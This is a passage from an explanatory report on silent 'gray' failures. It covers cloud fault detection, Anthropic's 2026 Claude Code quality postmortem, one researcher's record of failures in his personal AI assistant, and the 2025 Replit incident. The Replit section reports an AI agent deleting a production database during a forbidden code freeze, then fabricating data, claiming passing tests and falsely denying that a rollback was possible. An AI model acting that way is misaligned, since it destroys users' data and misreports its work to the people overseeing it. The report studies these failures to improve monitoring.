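A cloud provider can also find faults by comparing its machines, without knowing exactly what each should do. AWS's *Detecting gray failures with outlier detection in Amazon CloudWatch Contributor Insights* describes 50 servers, one of which passes its health checks but fails every customer request. The fleet's availability is still 98%, and no alarm sounds. AWS suggests counting errors by server and raising an alarm when one server produces, say, 70% of them. This works for a single bad machine, but if a faulty update made all 50 servers fail equally often, none would stand out, as with the delayed workers in Hadoop.

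A fixed limit on memory use is a poor way to detect leaks because a busy program may legitimately need far more memory than an idle one. RESIN, Azure's memory leak detector, instead compares machines with their own recent past. In *RESIN*, Lou, Chen and colleagues (2022) reasoned that differences in workload largely cancel out across thousands of machines, while a leak in a new release raises memory use on many of them. RESIN sets 20 levels of memory use, from 50 megabytes to 50 gigabytes. For each program and each level, it counts the machines on which the program uses at least that much.

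It then looks at the last 15 days of counts and treats the first two-thirds as a baseline. If the baseline has mean μ and standard deviation σ (a measure of how much the counts normally vary), RESIN flags any later count above

μ + 3σ

The test applies to the number of machines on which a program exceeds a memory threshold, not to the memory used on any one machine. Suppose a program normally exceeds 200 megabytes on about 1,000 machines, with a standard deviation of 20. RESIN would flag a count above 1,060, even if each machine was within its usual range. It then examines individual machines, records which parts of the program are holding memory, and restarts the program or the machine where safe. Unlike with EN3, a restart helps here because it frees the leaked memory.

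RESIN reported 564 suspected leaks in 14 months. Developers resolved 291 and judged seven of them false alarms. Unexpected reboots of customers' virtual machines due to low memory fell 41-fold between September 2020 and September 2021. The drop reflects RESIN's detection, its automatic restarts and the developers' repairs, and Azure had no comparison group without RESIN.

Azure's Gandalf looks for faults that software updates cause. Azure installs each update cluster by cluster over several weeks. According to the 2024 talk *Gray failure*, each cluster used to have its own watchdog, which stopped the update if more than a set number of machines failed. With a limit of five, no watchdog would stop an update that broke three machines in each of 100 clusters, even though it broke 300 in total. The watchdogs also missed faults that took time to appear, and when several updates overlapped, they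 picked one at random as the cause.

Gandalf collects data on failures and updates from the whole fleet. It looks for unusual failures, then checks which updates reached the affected machines beforehand, giving less weight to older evidence. Different updates reach a cluster at different times, so comparing clusters can separate a harmful update from a harmless one that arrived alongside it. Gandalf then estimates the effect on customers and recommends whether to stop the update. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) report in *Gandalf* that the system had a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 99.8% for updates to the software that manages Azure's machines. About 95 of every 100 updates it flagged were harmful, and it missed about two in every thousand harmful ones.

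### When it is hard to say what "working" means

Jeff Mogul, a computer scientist at Google, distinguished two kinds of gray failure at the workshop where Huang and colleagues presented their 2017 paper. Extrinsic gray failures, such as the EN3 and ZooKeeper outages, come from poor detectors that engineers can fix. Intrinsic ones occur because "working" is hard to define or measure. For example, an observer could have all the evidence about the network that loses 2% of its packets and still not know whether to call it working.

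By this distinction, most of the silent violations were extrinsic, because the documentation stated the guarantee but nobody had built a check for it. The other 13% involved guarantees that users assumed but nobody had documented, and some of those violations are closer to intrinsic.

Even availability is hard to define. Hauer and colleagues (2020), in *Meaningful Availability*, point out that the share of successful requests gives the most weight to the most active users. They propose a measure called user-uptime, which Google applied to its office software:

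user-uptime = total uptime of all users / (total uptime + total downtime of all users)

A user's uptime runs from a successful request until the next failed one, and downtime runs from a failed request until the next successful one. Long periods of inactivity do not count. Suppose that in one hour an automated program makes 9,910 successful requests, while nine people each make 10 requests that all fail. The success rate is 99.1%, but user-uptime is 10%, because the service worked for only one of its ten users. Hauer and colleagues also calculate the worst user-uptime for every length of time, from minutes to months, which distinguishes one long outage from many short ones.

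To measure user-uptime, someone still has to decide which requests failed, and a false answer counts as uptime if the service records it as a success. The refund agent's missing check is an extrinsic problem because the company has a written policy. If the same agent summarized a customer's complaint, engineers might disagree about how much it could leave out, and a better detector would not resolve that disagreement.

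## Claude Code, March and April 2026: a loss of quality that internal tests did not show

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers. It reads a project's files, edits them and runs commands, often over many hours. In March 2026 users began to complain that it had become careless and forgetful, but Anthropic's own tests at first showed nothing wrong. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the postmortem Anthropic published on April 23, traced the complaints to three changes in the harness. The models had not changed, and neither had the API, the interface through which other programs use them, so an operator who monitored only those parts would have found no problem.

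### Three changes on three schedules

The first two changes overlapped in time, and each of the three affected a different set of sessions.

| Change | In force | Models | Sessions affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those left on the default |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Those resumed after an idle hour |
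| Instruction to write less | April 16 to 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Those with the new instructions |

The effort setting controls how long a model thinks before it answers or acts. More thinking usually gives better work, but it takes longer and uses more of a subscriber's allowance. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results and was much faster on most tasks, so the company made it the default and explained the change in a dialog box. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most users stayed on medium. According to the postmortem, the company changed the default back to high on April 7.

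That date does not seem to apply to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the April 7 release restored high effort for Team and Enterprise accounts and for customers who use an API key or another cloud provider. Pro and Max subscribers had to wait for version 2.1.117 on April 22, judging by Anthropic's release notes. If so, Max subscribers had the lower default for seven weeks rather than five.

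The second change was meant to save tokens. Claude Code resends the whole conversation to the model on every turn, but the API caches its work on earlier messages, so it normally has to process only the new one. If the user is away for more than an hour, the cache expires, and the API has to process the whole conversation again when the next message arrives. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) summarizes remarks by Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who explained that in a conversation of 900,000 tokens, that message would use a significant part of the user's allowance.

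Anthropic decided to shorten such conversations by dropping the model's older reasoning. The harness normally keeps this reasoning in the history, so that the model has a record of why it made each edit. The plan failed as follows:

1. A user returns after more than an hour, and Claude Code tells the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning.
2. Claude Code should send this instruction once. Because of a bug, it repeats it on every turn for the rest of the session.
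3. Each new turn therefore removes the reasoning from the turns before it.
4. A message that the user sends while Claude is in the middle of using a tool also counts as a new turn, so the reasoning behind the current step disappears too.

The edits and the results of tool calls stayed in the history, but most of the reasons for them did not. For example, Claude might decide to keep an old function because another program still needed it. A few turns later, the history would still contain the function but not that decision, and Claude might delete the function. Users reported that Claude was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices.

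The third change was a short addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness gives the model. Opus 4.7, released on April 16, tends to write at length. To save tokens, Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the later investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on April 20.

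### Why the checks passed

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, so a test that runs a fresh session without a break doesn't trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic and involved how its servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week.

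The reviewers also lacked context. The bug arose from how Claude Code, the API and the model's thinking worked together, so a reviewer could not find it by reading only one part. Anthropic later reran its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

Users' complaints could have revealed what the internal tests missed. Anthropic was investigating them from early March, but at first could not distinguish them from the normal variation in feedback. What users experienced depended on the date and on their habits. On April 1, a programmer who had kept the default effort and resumed an old session could have had two problems at once, while a colleague who had chosen high effort and worked without long breaks had neither. The changelog also lists 13 releases between March 26 and April 10, so users had little chance of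 working out which change had caused their problems.

As in AWS's latency example, an average can hide a fault in one slice of traffic. If the fault affects a share s of sessions and lowers their success rate by d, the overall success rate falls by

s × d

Anthropic has not published the share of sessions affected, but a hypothetical example shows why such a bug is hard to detect. Suppose that 5% of sessions resume after an idle hour and that the bug cuts their success rate from 80% to 60%. The overall rate falls by 0.05 × 20, or one percentage point. Ordinary variation can hide a change that small unless the operator measures a great many sessions. But a user who leaves a session idle over lunch every day would see a 20-point drop in success rate when resuming it. Comparing resumed sessions with fresh ones would also show the 20-point difference.

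### The trace in the cache

The bug did leave an operational signal in the form of repeated cache misses. The API caches its work on earlier text and can reuse it only if that text has not changed. Claude Code kept changing the text by removing old reasoning on every turn. Anthropic believes the cache misses are why some users used up their allowances faster than expected.

In February, Willison (2026) quoted a member of the Claude Code team as saying that the team already ran alerts on the cache hit rate and declared an incident when it fell too low. The postmortem does not mention whether an alert went off. An overall hit rate could have hidden the bug, just as an overall success rate could. If the hit rate fell from 90% to 35% in 5% of sessions, the overall rate would still be about 87%.

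Allowances could also have drained for several other reasons. PiunikaWeb's *Claude Max subscribers left frustrated after usage limits drained rapidly* (2026) described such complaints on March 24, two days before the bug shipped. MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026) reported that one subscriber's usage jumped from 21% to 100% on a single prompt, and that a different caching bug had drained allowances less than a month earlier. On April 1 Anthropic fixed two more causes of cache misses, one dating from early March.

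Anthropic's staff first offered other explanations. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps* reports that Lydia Hallie of Anthropic attributed the problem mainly to tighter limits at busy times and to very long conversations. On April 12 Cherny replied to a complaint by cmaster11 (2026), *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*. He said that one of the main causes was the quota used by resuming long conversations after an hour, and that the team had ruled out other regressions in the harness. He did not mention the bug that Anthropic had fixed two days earlier, so the team may not yet have connected it with the complaints.

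Even a clear fall in cache hits does not show that an agent's work has become worse. In July 2026 a bug in LiteLLM, a program that forwards requests to various model providers, broke caching for some Claude Code users. Wang, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) wrote in *Incident Report* that hit rates fell from about 90% to between 25% and 45%, and that teams' daily spending doubled or tripled. Every request still returned a success code and a correct answer. An operator with only the cache figures could not have told this incident from the one in March. At most, an operator can use the figures to choose which sessions to examine.

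### Who noticed

Anthropic credits the discovery to users who sent reports through Claude Code's feedback command or posted reproducible examples. One widely shared analysis came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at AMD, according to LeadDev. InfoQ reports that she examined 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first toward editing files straight away. Anyone with stored traces can measure this kind of change in behavior without judging whether each edit was right.

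In early April, Cherny disputed part of the analysis on Hacker News, writing as bcherny. Claude Code had stopped displaying the model's thinking, so the stored transcripts no longer contained it, and he suspected this had distorted Laurenzo's figures for how deeply the model thought. He also defended medium effort as the best balance for most users. When another programmer described hasty work even at high effort, Cherny asked for the session's feedback number so the team could check whether there was a fault or the result was "within variance".

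His objection about the missing thinking was reasonable, but it does not affect counts of how often the agent read and edited files. But the analysis covers only one set of session files, and the work in them may have changed over the months. It also dated a 67% drop in thinking depth to late February, before any of the three changes took effect. Some programmers on the same forum complained of a similar decline when they used Opus 4.6 through other companies' tools, which changes to Claude Code could not have caused. The postmortem probably explains much of what users noticed in March and April, but not every complaint.

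The size of the loss remains unclear from outside measurements. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, cites the security firm TrustedSec, which measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. This figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 3%, which comes from one evaluation of one change, because TrustedSec combined defects, security problems and completed tasks. Nolan also cites another security firm, Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the older Opus 4.1. The difference is so small that it provides little evidence of a recent decline.

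According to Nolan, Anthropic's early statements implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some users said they felt "gaslit". Anthropic collected users' reports, as the cloud researchers recommend, but its own tests contradicted those reports, and for weeks it gave the tests more weight.

Users could complain because most of them were watching the agent work. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who worried about a separate issue, that Claude Code hands some tasks to a cheaper model. The user wrote that a loss of quality is obvious when a person is at the keyboard but stays hidden in an automated pipeline until several tasks later. The same applies to the caching bug, whose silence span was short for programmers at their desks but could have been much longer for companies that ran the agent unattended.

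### The bugs of 2025 and what Anthropic changed

Anthropic had dealt with a similar episode seven months earlier. In September 2025 it published a postmortem on three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its models. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) gives the following details:

- An error in routing requests by context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on August 31.
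- A wrongly configured group of servers corrupted some output from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28, and from Sonnet 4 between August 25 and September 2.
- A fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The worst hour was far from typical. Anthropic's status report *Model output quality* (2025) described a bug that affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests from August 5 and grew worse from August 29 until the fix on September 4. An average over all of August would have barely shown it. As in 2026, each fault produced different symptoms, users' reports pointed to no single cause, and their detailed accounts helped engineers isolate the bugs.

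Afterwards Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, quality evaluations in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising privacy. The first two promises suggest that its existing evaluations were too coarse and covered too little of the service. Mike Hearn, a programmer quoted by InfoQ, objected that Anthropic was relying on evaluations when the compiler fault seemed to call for an ordinary unit test. The 2026 caching bug weakens his point a little, because unit tests did not catch it. But evaluations failed again too, since the set Anthropic ran before adding the length limit did not detect the 3% drop.

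The 2025 bugs affected the API as well as Claude Code, but the 2026 bugs arose in the harness, so an evaluation that sends questions directly to the model can detect only the 2025 kind. After the 2026 episode, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It also promised a trial period and a gradual rollout for any change that might make the agent less capable. More of its staff will use the exact public version, and its automated code reviewer will have access to more of the company's code.

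The broader evaluations would probably catch another prompt change like the one in April. Having staff use the public version may help less against a bug like the caching one, since the display change hid that bug in the public version too. A gradual rollout lets engineers compare users who have a change with users who do not, much as Gandalf compares clusters in Azure. But if a change degrades only resumed sessions, engineers would need to compare those sessions separately, because a comparison across all users dilutes the effect just as an overall average does.

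### Which of the three was a gray failure?

The caching bug fits the definition closely. Users found the agent forgetful while reviews, tests and the API all appeared normal. In the previous section's terms, the bug was extrinsic, because Anthropic knew what the feature should do and a program could have checked it. The bug would have broken an Oathkeeper-style rule that an idle hour must precede every deletion of reasoning, and a check would have caught this on the second turn after a user returned. Fixing the bug did not end every objection. One commenter quoted by InfoQ thought it wrong to risk the quality of a resumed session with even a single deletion for the sake of speed or cost.

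The change in default effort is harder to classify. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly worse results at medium effort, but it considered the gain in speed worth the loss. Many of the users who complained disagreed. The change still technically meets the definition of a gray failure, but a better detector would only have measured the loss more precisely. Anthropic and these users disagreed about what counts as healthy, and Anthropic resolved the dispute by giving way to them.

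It is unclear what most users thought. The majority stayed on medium effort, perhaps because it suited them or because they never noticed the setting. One programmer in the discussion with bcherny learned of the new default only after the quality of the output "nosedived", and lost about a day repairing the damage. If one user's dissatisfaction is enough to count as a gray failure, almost any design compromise is one. An operator can narrow the term by setting a standard in advance, such as a minimum success rate on a set of tasks, but users may reject the standard too.

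The instruction to write less falls between the other two cases because Anthropic added it deliberately but didn't know how it would affect quality. It was therefore an ordinary gray failure until the broader evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic then agreed with its users that quality had fallen and withdrew the instruction at once. Yet in March it had knowingly accepted a small loss of quality from medium effort. Anthropic has not published the size of that loss, so outsiders cannot tell whether it applied the same standard both times.

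## A personal assistant's 22 silent failures over eight weeks

Wei Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that, unlike Claude Code, works mostly on a schedule with no programmer watching. In June 2026 he published a study of 22 silent failures in the assistant over eight weeks. He knows of no other long-term record of a working agent system that traces each silent failure to its cause.

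The assistant uses OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and has run continuously since March 2026. About 40 scheduled jobs follow research papers and other sources, look for connections in a store of notes, and send the results to the user's chat apps. By the end of the study the system had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks, which test whether stated rules about the system hold, for example that every job in the registry also appears in the machine's schedule.

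Most of these defenses did not exist when the early failures happened. In early April, according to blog posts by Wu (2026), the system had 692 unit tests and 36 governance checks. All the tests were passing when a user remarked that no notifications about new papers had arrived for three days. Three jobs had started without loading their settings, so the system was sending WhatsApp messages to a placeholder phone number, and no error appeared in the logs.

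### Which failures counted, and how Wu sorted them

A failure qualified for the study if it persisted for some time while the system's indicators looked normal. Wu also included a few failures that raised an alert nobody could act on. For example, an evening digest failed for two days with the message "502 Bad Gateway". The daytime jobs had used up a backup model provider's free quota. The provider's reply gave this reason, but three programs in turn shortened the reply until the reason was gone. Wu accepts that others might judge two or three of the 22 differently.

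He wrote a full account of each failure's cause and sorted the failures into five classes.

| Class | Failures | What typically goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A. Environment and platform quirks | 1 | Code that works on the development machine fails on the production machine |
| B. Mismatched design assumptions | 4 | A program reads the model's reply line by line, the model skips a line, and every later field shifts |
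| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | A summary counts the checks that fail but ignores the checks that crash |
| D. Chained hallucination and fabrication | 4 | A model turns an error message into a false report |
| E. Omitted operations and forensic blind spots | 8 | A new job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule |

Wu classified the failures with Anthropic's Claude, which also helped write the incident reports and the paper. The two had built and run the system, so they were judging their own work, and no independent reviewer repeated the classification. Wu has published the incident reports and the code, and the checking engine is available as a package, *openclaw-ontology-engine*. Outsiders can therefore confirm the number of tests and checks, but assigning each failure to a class is still a matter of judgment.

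The counts also come from a single system, and Wu does not expect the proportions to hold elsewhere. Silent failures do occur in other systems. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 170 confirmed cases in 1,030 traces from seven agent frameworks, but those agents were working on security tasks, and the rate is not comparable with anything in Wu's study.

### The "Hugging Face platform crisis"

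Every night one of the assistant's jobs goes through about 290 notes. A model first extracts noteworthy signals from the notes, and a second call to a model combines the signals into an analysis. One night this job reported a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. There was no such crisis. The report came about as follows:

1. A note contained a malformed character from a scraped web page. The program crashed while writing its request to the model, so it sent only part of the request.
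2. The receiving server rejected the fragment with error code 400.
3. The job's logging function printed the error to standard output, the channel that a program uses for its results. The next program took everything on that channel to be extracted signals.
4. The store of signals filled up with lines reading "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".
5. The second model call, with instructions to find a pattern in the signals, produced a confident analysis of trouble at a technology platform.
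6. The system sent the analysis to the user as a routine digest.

Wu added several protections, including one that removes malformed characters from the text. The most important was a three-character change that sent the logging function's messages to the separate error channel, so the model no longer received them.

Wu divides nearly every failure in the study into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer. The trigger is the external event that starts the failure, here the malformed character. The amplifier is the design flaw that spreads it, here the logging function that mixed errors with data. The concealer keeps people from noticing the failure. In this case, much of the concealment came from the model's polished prose. In other cases, a status file recorded "ok" regardless of what had happened.

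The division matters for repairs because a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. Fixing one trigger prevents very little, since scraped web pages will always contain another odd character. According to Wu, every failure that came back had been repaired only at the trigger. In one case he fixed a script that used a programming library without loading it. Two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight other scripts. Each script hit an error in a new validation step, skipped the step and carried on, and all the tests passed.

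### A note that muted the assistant for 13 hours

In another incident, the agent finished handling an alert and wrote "task complete" in HEARTBEAT.md. It chose the name as it would for any notes file, but OpenClaw reserved that file for its own use.

An OpenClaw heartbeat, unlike a server's, is a scheduled turn in which the model checks whether anything needs the user's attention and, if nothing does, replies with a set phrase. Any text in the reserved file activated the heartbeat instructions. The model followed them and answered every message from the user with the set phrase. The gateway, the program that passes messages to the chat apps, removed the phrase before delivery because users are not supposed to see it, so the user received nothing for 13 hours.

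This was a gray failure in the strict sense, since the user could tell immediately that the assistant was not answering. A probe that sent the assistant a message and waited for the answer to arrive in the chat app would have caught it. Checking the model's output before it reached the gateway would have missed it, because a reply existed at that point.

Wu's system now intercepts any attempt by the model to write to a file with a special meaning. According to OpenClaw's documentation page *Heartbeat*, users now set these instructions with a dedicated command, which should make the accident less likely. The gateway still drops a message that consists only of the old phrase.

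### Diagnostic tools that could not look

The longest silent failure in the study lasted 60 days. Backups to an external disk were failing with a permission error. Over several weeks, Wu investigated six possible causes, all of which the evidence ruled out: the disk's format, file ownership, access lists, interference from another program, locked snapshots and a loose connection.

The actual cause was a privacy protection in macOS. By default, programs started by the scheduler cannot access the whole disk, so the operating system blocked the backup. It also blocked the diagnostic tools, which ran from the same scheduler. The tools that list open files, access rights and snapshots returned empty output, and the diagnostic program recorded it as normal. An empty list of open files could mean that no program was using the disk or that the tool lacked permission to check. Wu found the denials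 only in the operating system's log. His tools now record error messages separately and mark a denial as a finding.

The cloud researchers recommend collecting evidence from several sources, but here the sources and the thing they were examining all shared a fault. Panorama's majority vote went wrong in the same way when many of its reporters were overloaded at once. In another outage in Wu's study, the gateway was down for nine hours because a quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, a monitoring program logged a warning without alerting anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway was working. Wu now sends news of a gateway failure by a route that bypasses the gateway.

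### Is "fail-plausible" worse than gray failure?

Wu calls a system fail-plausible when it turns an internal error into fluent, false output and delivers it to the user. He applies the term to the four class D failures. The Hugging Face report is the clearest example. In another, the system stored an alert in the chat history as though the assistant had written it. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied with instructions for giving the scheduler full access to the disk. In a third, the model received a list of research papers as background and announced that the user's project had released a new version, citing a version number that existed only in an internal file.

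Weeks later, the advice about disk access turned out to point toward the solution to the backup problem. Wu still counts it as a fabrication because the model had no evidence for it when it gave the advice.

He regards class D as unique to systems with language models, but one of its four cases casts doubt on this. When the model call behind a weekly review failed, a simple filter ran instead. It sent the user leftover headings in place of a review and recorded that the model had done the work. The output passed casual inspection for weeks, though no model had written any of it.

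Wu claims more broadly that fail-plausible escalates gray failure, because the fault also gives the observer convincing false evidence. But false evidence of health is older than language models. The stuck ZooKeeper leader answered "imok", and the silent violations that Lou and colleagues studied produced well-formed but wrong answers.

None of the automated monitors read the Hugging Face report, so they missed the problem as they would in an ordinary gray failure. The report misled its reader, who is the user in the cloud model. A reader who believes a false report sees no reason to complain, just like the customers whom the refund agent misled. Fail-plausible output can therefore be worse than a gray failure, mainly because it misleads the user.

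Wu's diagnosis weakens the claim further. He says the model did what language models do, which is to continue the text they receive coherently, and that the fault lay in the system that gave it error messages as data. If so, evidence of the fault existed before the model ran, and a search of the stored signals for "HTTP Error 400" would have found it. An observer that inspects the model's input can catch such an error while it still looks like one, without having to detect it from the finished text.

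The diagnosis slightly understates the model's part in the failure, since the model could have replied that its input contained only error messages. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) gives evidence from outside Wu's system that models pass on bad data even after a warning. Its experiments concern services that answer a faulty request as if it were correct, for example by ignoring a misspelled filter and returning too many records. Of 15 public research services, 11 did this for at least one plausible mistake. When a check detected the fault and plainly warned the agent that the result had failed, the agent still reported the wrong number in 64.4% of runs. The outcome depended far less on the model when the harness decided what to do with a failed result, which supports Wu's choice to repair the surrounding system.

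### Who noticed, and after how long

A person discovered about 70% of the failures, either by reading the assistant's output or by noticing that an expected message had not arrived. One digest "looked shallow", for example, and on another day the previous day's analysis had not come. Wu began spending 30 minutes a week reviewing the assistant as a user, with no programming allowed. He considered how many alerts were noise, how late messages arrived, how informative they were and how good the replies were. In these sessions he continued to find more silent failures than the automated checks did.

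Unit tests found almost none of the failures, but Wu points out that this is partly a result of how he chose the cases, since a failure that a test catches never becomes silent. He also suspects that he is an unusually attentive user. The 70% figure is a good reason to read an agent's output regularly, but it does not predict how many failures a busier operator would find.

Partway through the study, Wu went back over the first 15 failures and asked whether the governance checks could have prevented them.

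| Question | Failures out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Could the checks in place beforehand have fully prevented it? | 0 |
| Could they have given a partial warning? | 2 |
| Did it belong to a category that no check covered? | 12 |
| Do the checks added afterward block a recurrence at least in part? | 13 |

The same selection effect partly explains the zero, because a failure that the checks could fully prevent would rarely have entered the study. The 13 include failures that Wu rated as only half blocked. In a separate exercise, he staged 16 kinds of damage, ten of them copied from known failures. The checks caught all 16, but only after he added more checks in response to the first run. Wu concludes that such checks stop old failures from returning but do little against new kinds. The figures fit this conclusion, but 15 cases are too few to measure how much the checks help against new kinds of failure.

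Wu reports that the failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The duration depended less on the complexity of the code than on how far the fault was from anything that anyone observed. Unit tests or the next run quickly exposed ordinary programming errors, but faults in deployment, operating-system permissions or the monitoring itself could go undetected for weeks.

He therefore proposes that operators report percentiles of the silence span, such as the median and the 90th percentile, alongside the usual mean time to repair. In his experience, silent failures took 10 to 100 times as long to detect as to repair. If a failure goes unnoticed for ten days and then takes four hours to fix, halving the repair time would shorten the episode by two hours, or less than 1%, while halving the silence span would shorten it by five days.

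Operators would have to agree on when a silence ends. If it ends when someone notices a problem, the backup failure was silent for less than 60 days, because Wu spent weeks of that time investigating it. If it ends when someone has enough information to act, 60 days is fair. The measure also leaves out every failure that nobody has found. An operator who rarely looks will find mostly the obvious faults, and so may report shorter silence spans than a careful operator.

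In September 2026 Wu found a failure that was already under way when he published the study in June, which shows how much the original figures could miss. Two jobs had been passing unrecognized options to the program that saves notes. Each time, the program discarded the content, saved a note that contained only the name of the first option, and reported success. This happened 327 times over about five months, and the notes went into the nightly analysis. Wu found the failure only because a count in an unrelated check came out as zero.

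### Breaking the system to prove that a check works

When a check never fires, the system may be healthy or the check may not work. To find out which, Wu deliberately introduces the violation that a new check should catch, confirms that the check reports it, and then undoes the damage. He is using chaos engineering, the practice of injecting faults into running services to see whether they survive, to test the monitors.

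Wu adopted the rule because 67 governance checks had been passing for months without testing anything. The program that runs the checks looked for each one's code in a particular field of a settings file. For these 67, the code was in a field with a different name, so the program ran an empty instruction, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this when he sabotaged the system to test a new rule and the check still passed. Sabotage also exposed checks that searched the files for a certain phrase and found it in their own code.

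Wu also tests whether a detector is needed by switching it off and rerunning a past failure that it catches. If the system still flags the failure, something else is catching it and the detector may be useless.

The sabotage has to break the real system, because an invented example can contain the same mistake as the check. One of Wu's alerts was supposed to fire when no language model was available, but it searched for a phrase that the monitored program had never written. Its unit test still passed because the test supplied that phrase.

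Even a check that passes this trial has been shown to catch only the violation its author thought of. In his October 2026 follow-up, Wu tried to automate part of what the human reader does. Five fixed rules search the assistant's output for known signs of trouble, such as error codes in text meant for the user. If a rule fires, an LLM judge reads the text, and the program discards any accusation the judge cannot support with an exact quotation. In offline tests, the rules caught all six known fabrications and raised no false alarms on four sound texts, but they missed all four fabrications of a new kind. Of 24 past failures, 16 had left no text for such a system to read.

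The observer then ran for 12 days with alerts enabled and raised none, so its precision, the share of its alerts that were correct, is zero divided by zero. Wu had committed in writing to report such a result as undefined, so that he would not be tempted to present a quiet period as a success.

He also kept a log of the observer's own silent failures, which reached ten by the end of the study period. In one, the judge received only the first 2,000 characters of an intact document and reported that the document was cut off. In another, the setting meant to let the observer raise alerts was not connected to the program that ran the observer. Wu found that fault because he checked the connection before switching the setting on. Otherwise the observer would have stayed in its trial mode, and the lack of alerts would have made the system look healthy.

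## Replit and Cursor: agents that gave users false accounts

Wu could compare his assistant's output with its code and logs because he had built the system. People who use a company's agent often know only what the agent tells them. In 2025, Replit's coding agent and Cursor's support bot each gave users a false account of what had gone wrong.

### Replit: a deleted database and a rollback that worked

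On Replit, people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app and posting about it on X. The agent deleted the app's production database, which held the live data, during a code freeze, when Lemkin had forbidden any changes. SaaStr lost records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The development version of the app used the same database, so the agent's experiments could affect the live data.

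The agent had started making false statements several days earlier. Gil reports in *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session* that by the fourth day it had produced fake reports and filled the database with people who did not exist. Lemkin's posts let readers roughly compare the project's state with the agent's account of it.

| Date | State of the project | Agent's account |
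|---|---|---|
| By July 13 | The database contains invented people | Fake reports |
| July 17 | The app still has bugs | The unit tests pass |
| July 17 or 18 | A command deletes the production data | The database "appears empty" |
| July 18 | Replit holds backups | No rollback is possible |

Lemkin discovered the deletion on July 18. According to *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* (Athrappully, 2025), a batch job failed and Lemkin pressed the agent to explain why. News reports disagree on whether the deletion happened that day or the day before, so the deletion's silence span was less than two days. The failed job was useful evidence because it did not depend on anything the agent wrote. An ordinary error alarm would probably have missed the deletion, because a database reports success when it carries out a valid delete command.

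The agent's next false claim was too pessimistic. It told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, would not work, and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The rollback worked the next day, according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Two sources could have shown immediately that the agent was wrong. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, described a rollback that also reversed database changes. Neon, the company that ran the databases, had explained before the incident that Replit saved every version of an app, including its code and data, as a checkpoint.

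TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Lemkin called the agent's statements lies, but a model with no information about rollbacks may have guessed. He later told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent instead of relying on it.

The agent's confession deserves the same caution. When questioned, it said it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, and several news reports gave this as the cause. But the explanation came from the same model that had been wrong about the tests and the rollback. The letter of apology it wrote at Lemkin's request left out the worst facts. A log of the agent's commands could show what its queries returned and when it ran the deletion, but not whether anything like panic was involved.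 Masad promised a postmortem to establish what had happened.

Within 72 hours, Masad announced separate databases for development and production, better rollbacks, agent access to Replit's documentation, and a planning mode in which the agent can't change anything. The separate databases soon launched in beta, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. They should prevent most repeats of the deletion, and access to the documentation should keep the agent from repeating its false claim about rollbacks. None of the four changes checks whether the agent's statements about tests or data are true. SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

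### Cursor: a login fault that became a policy

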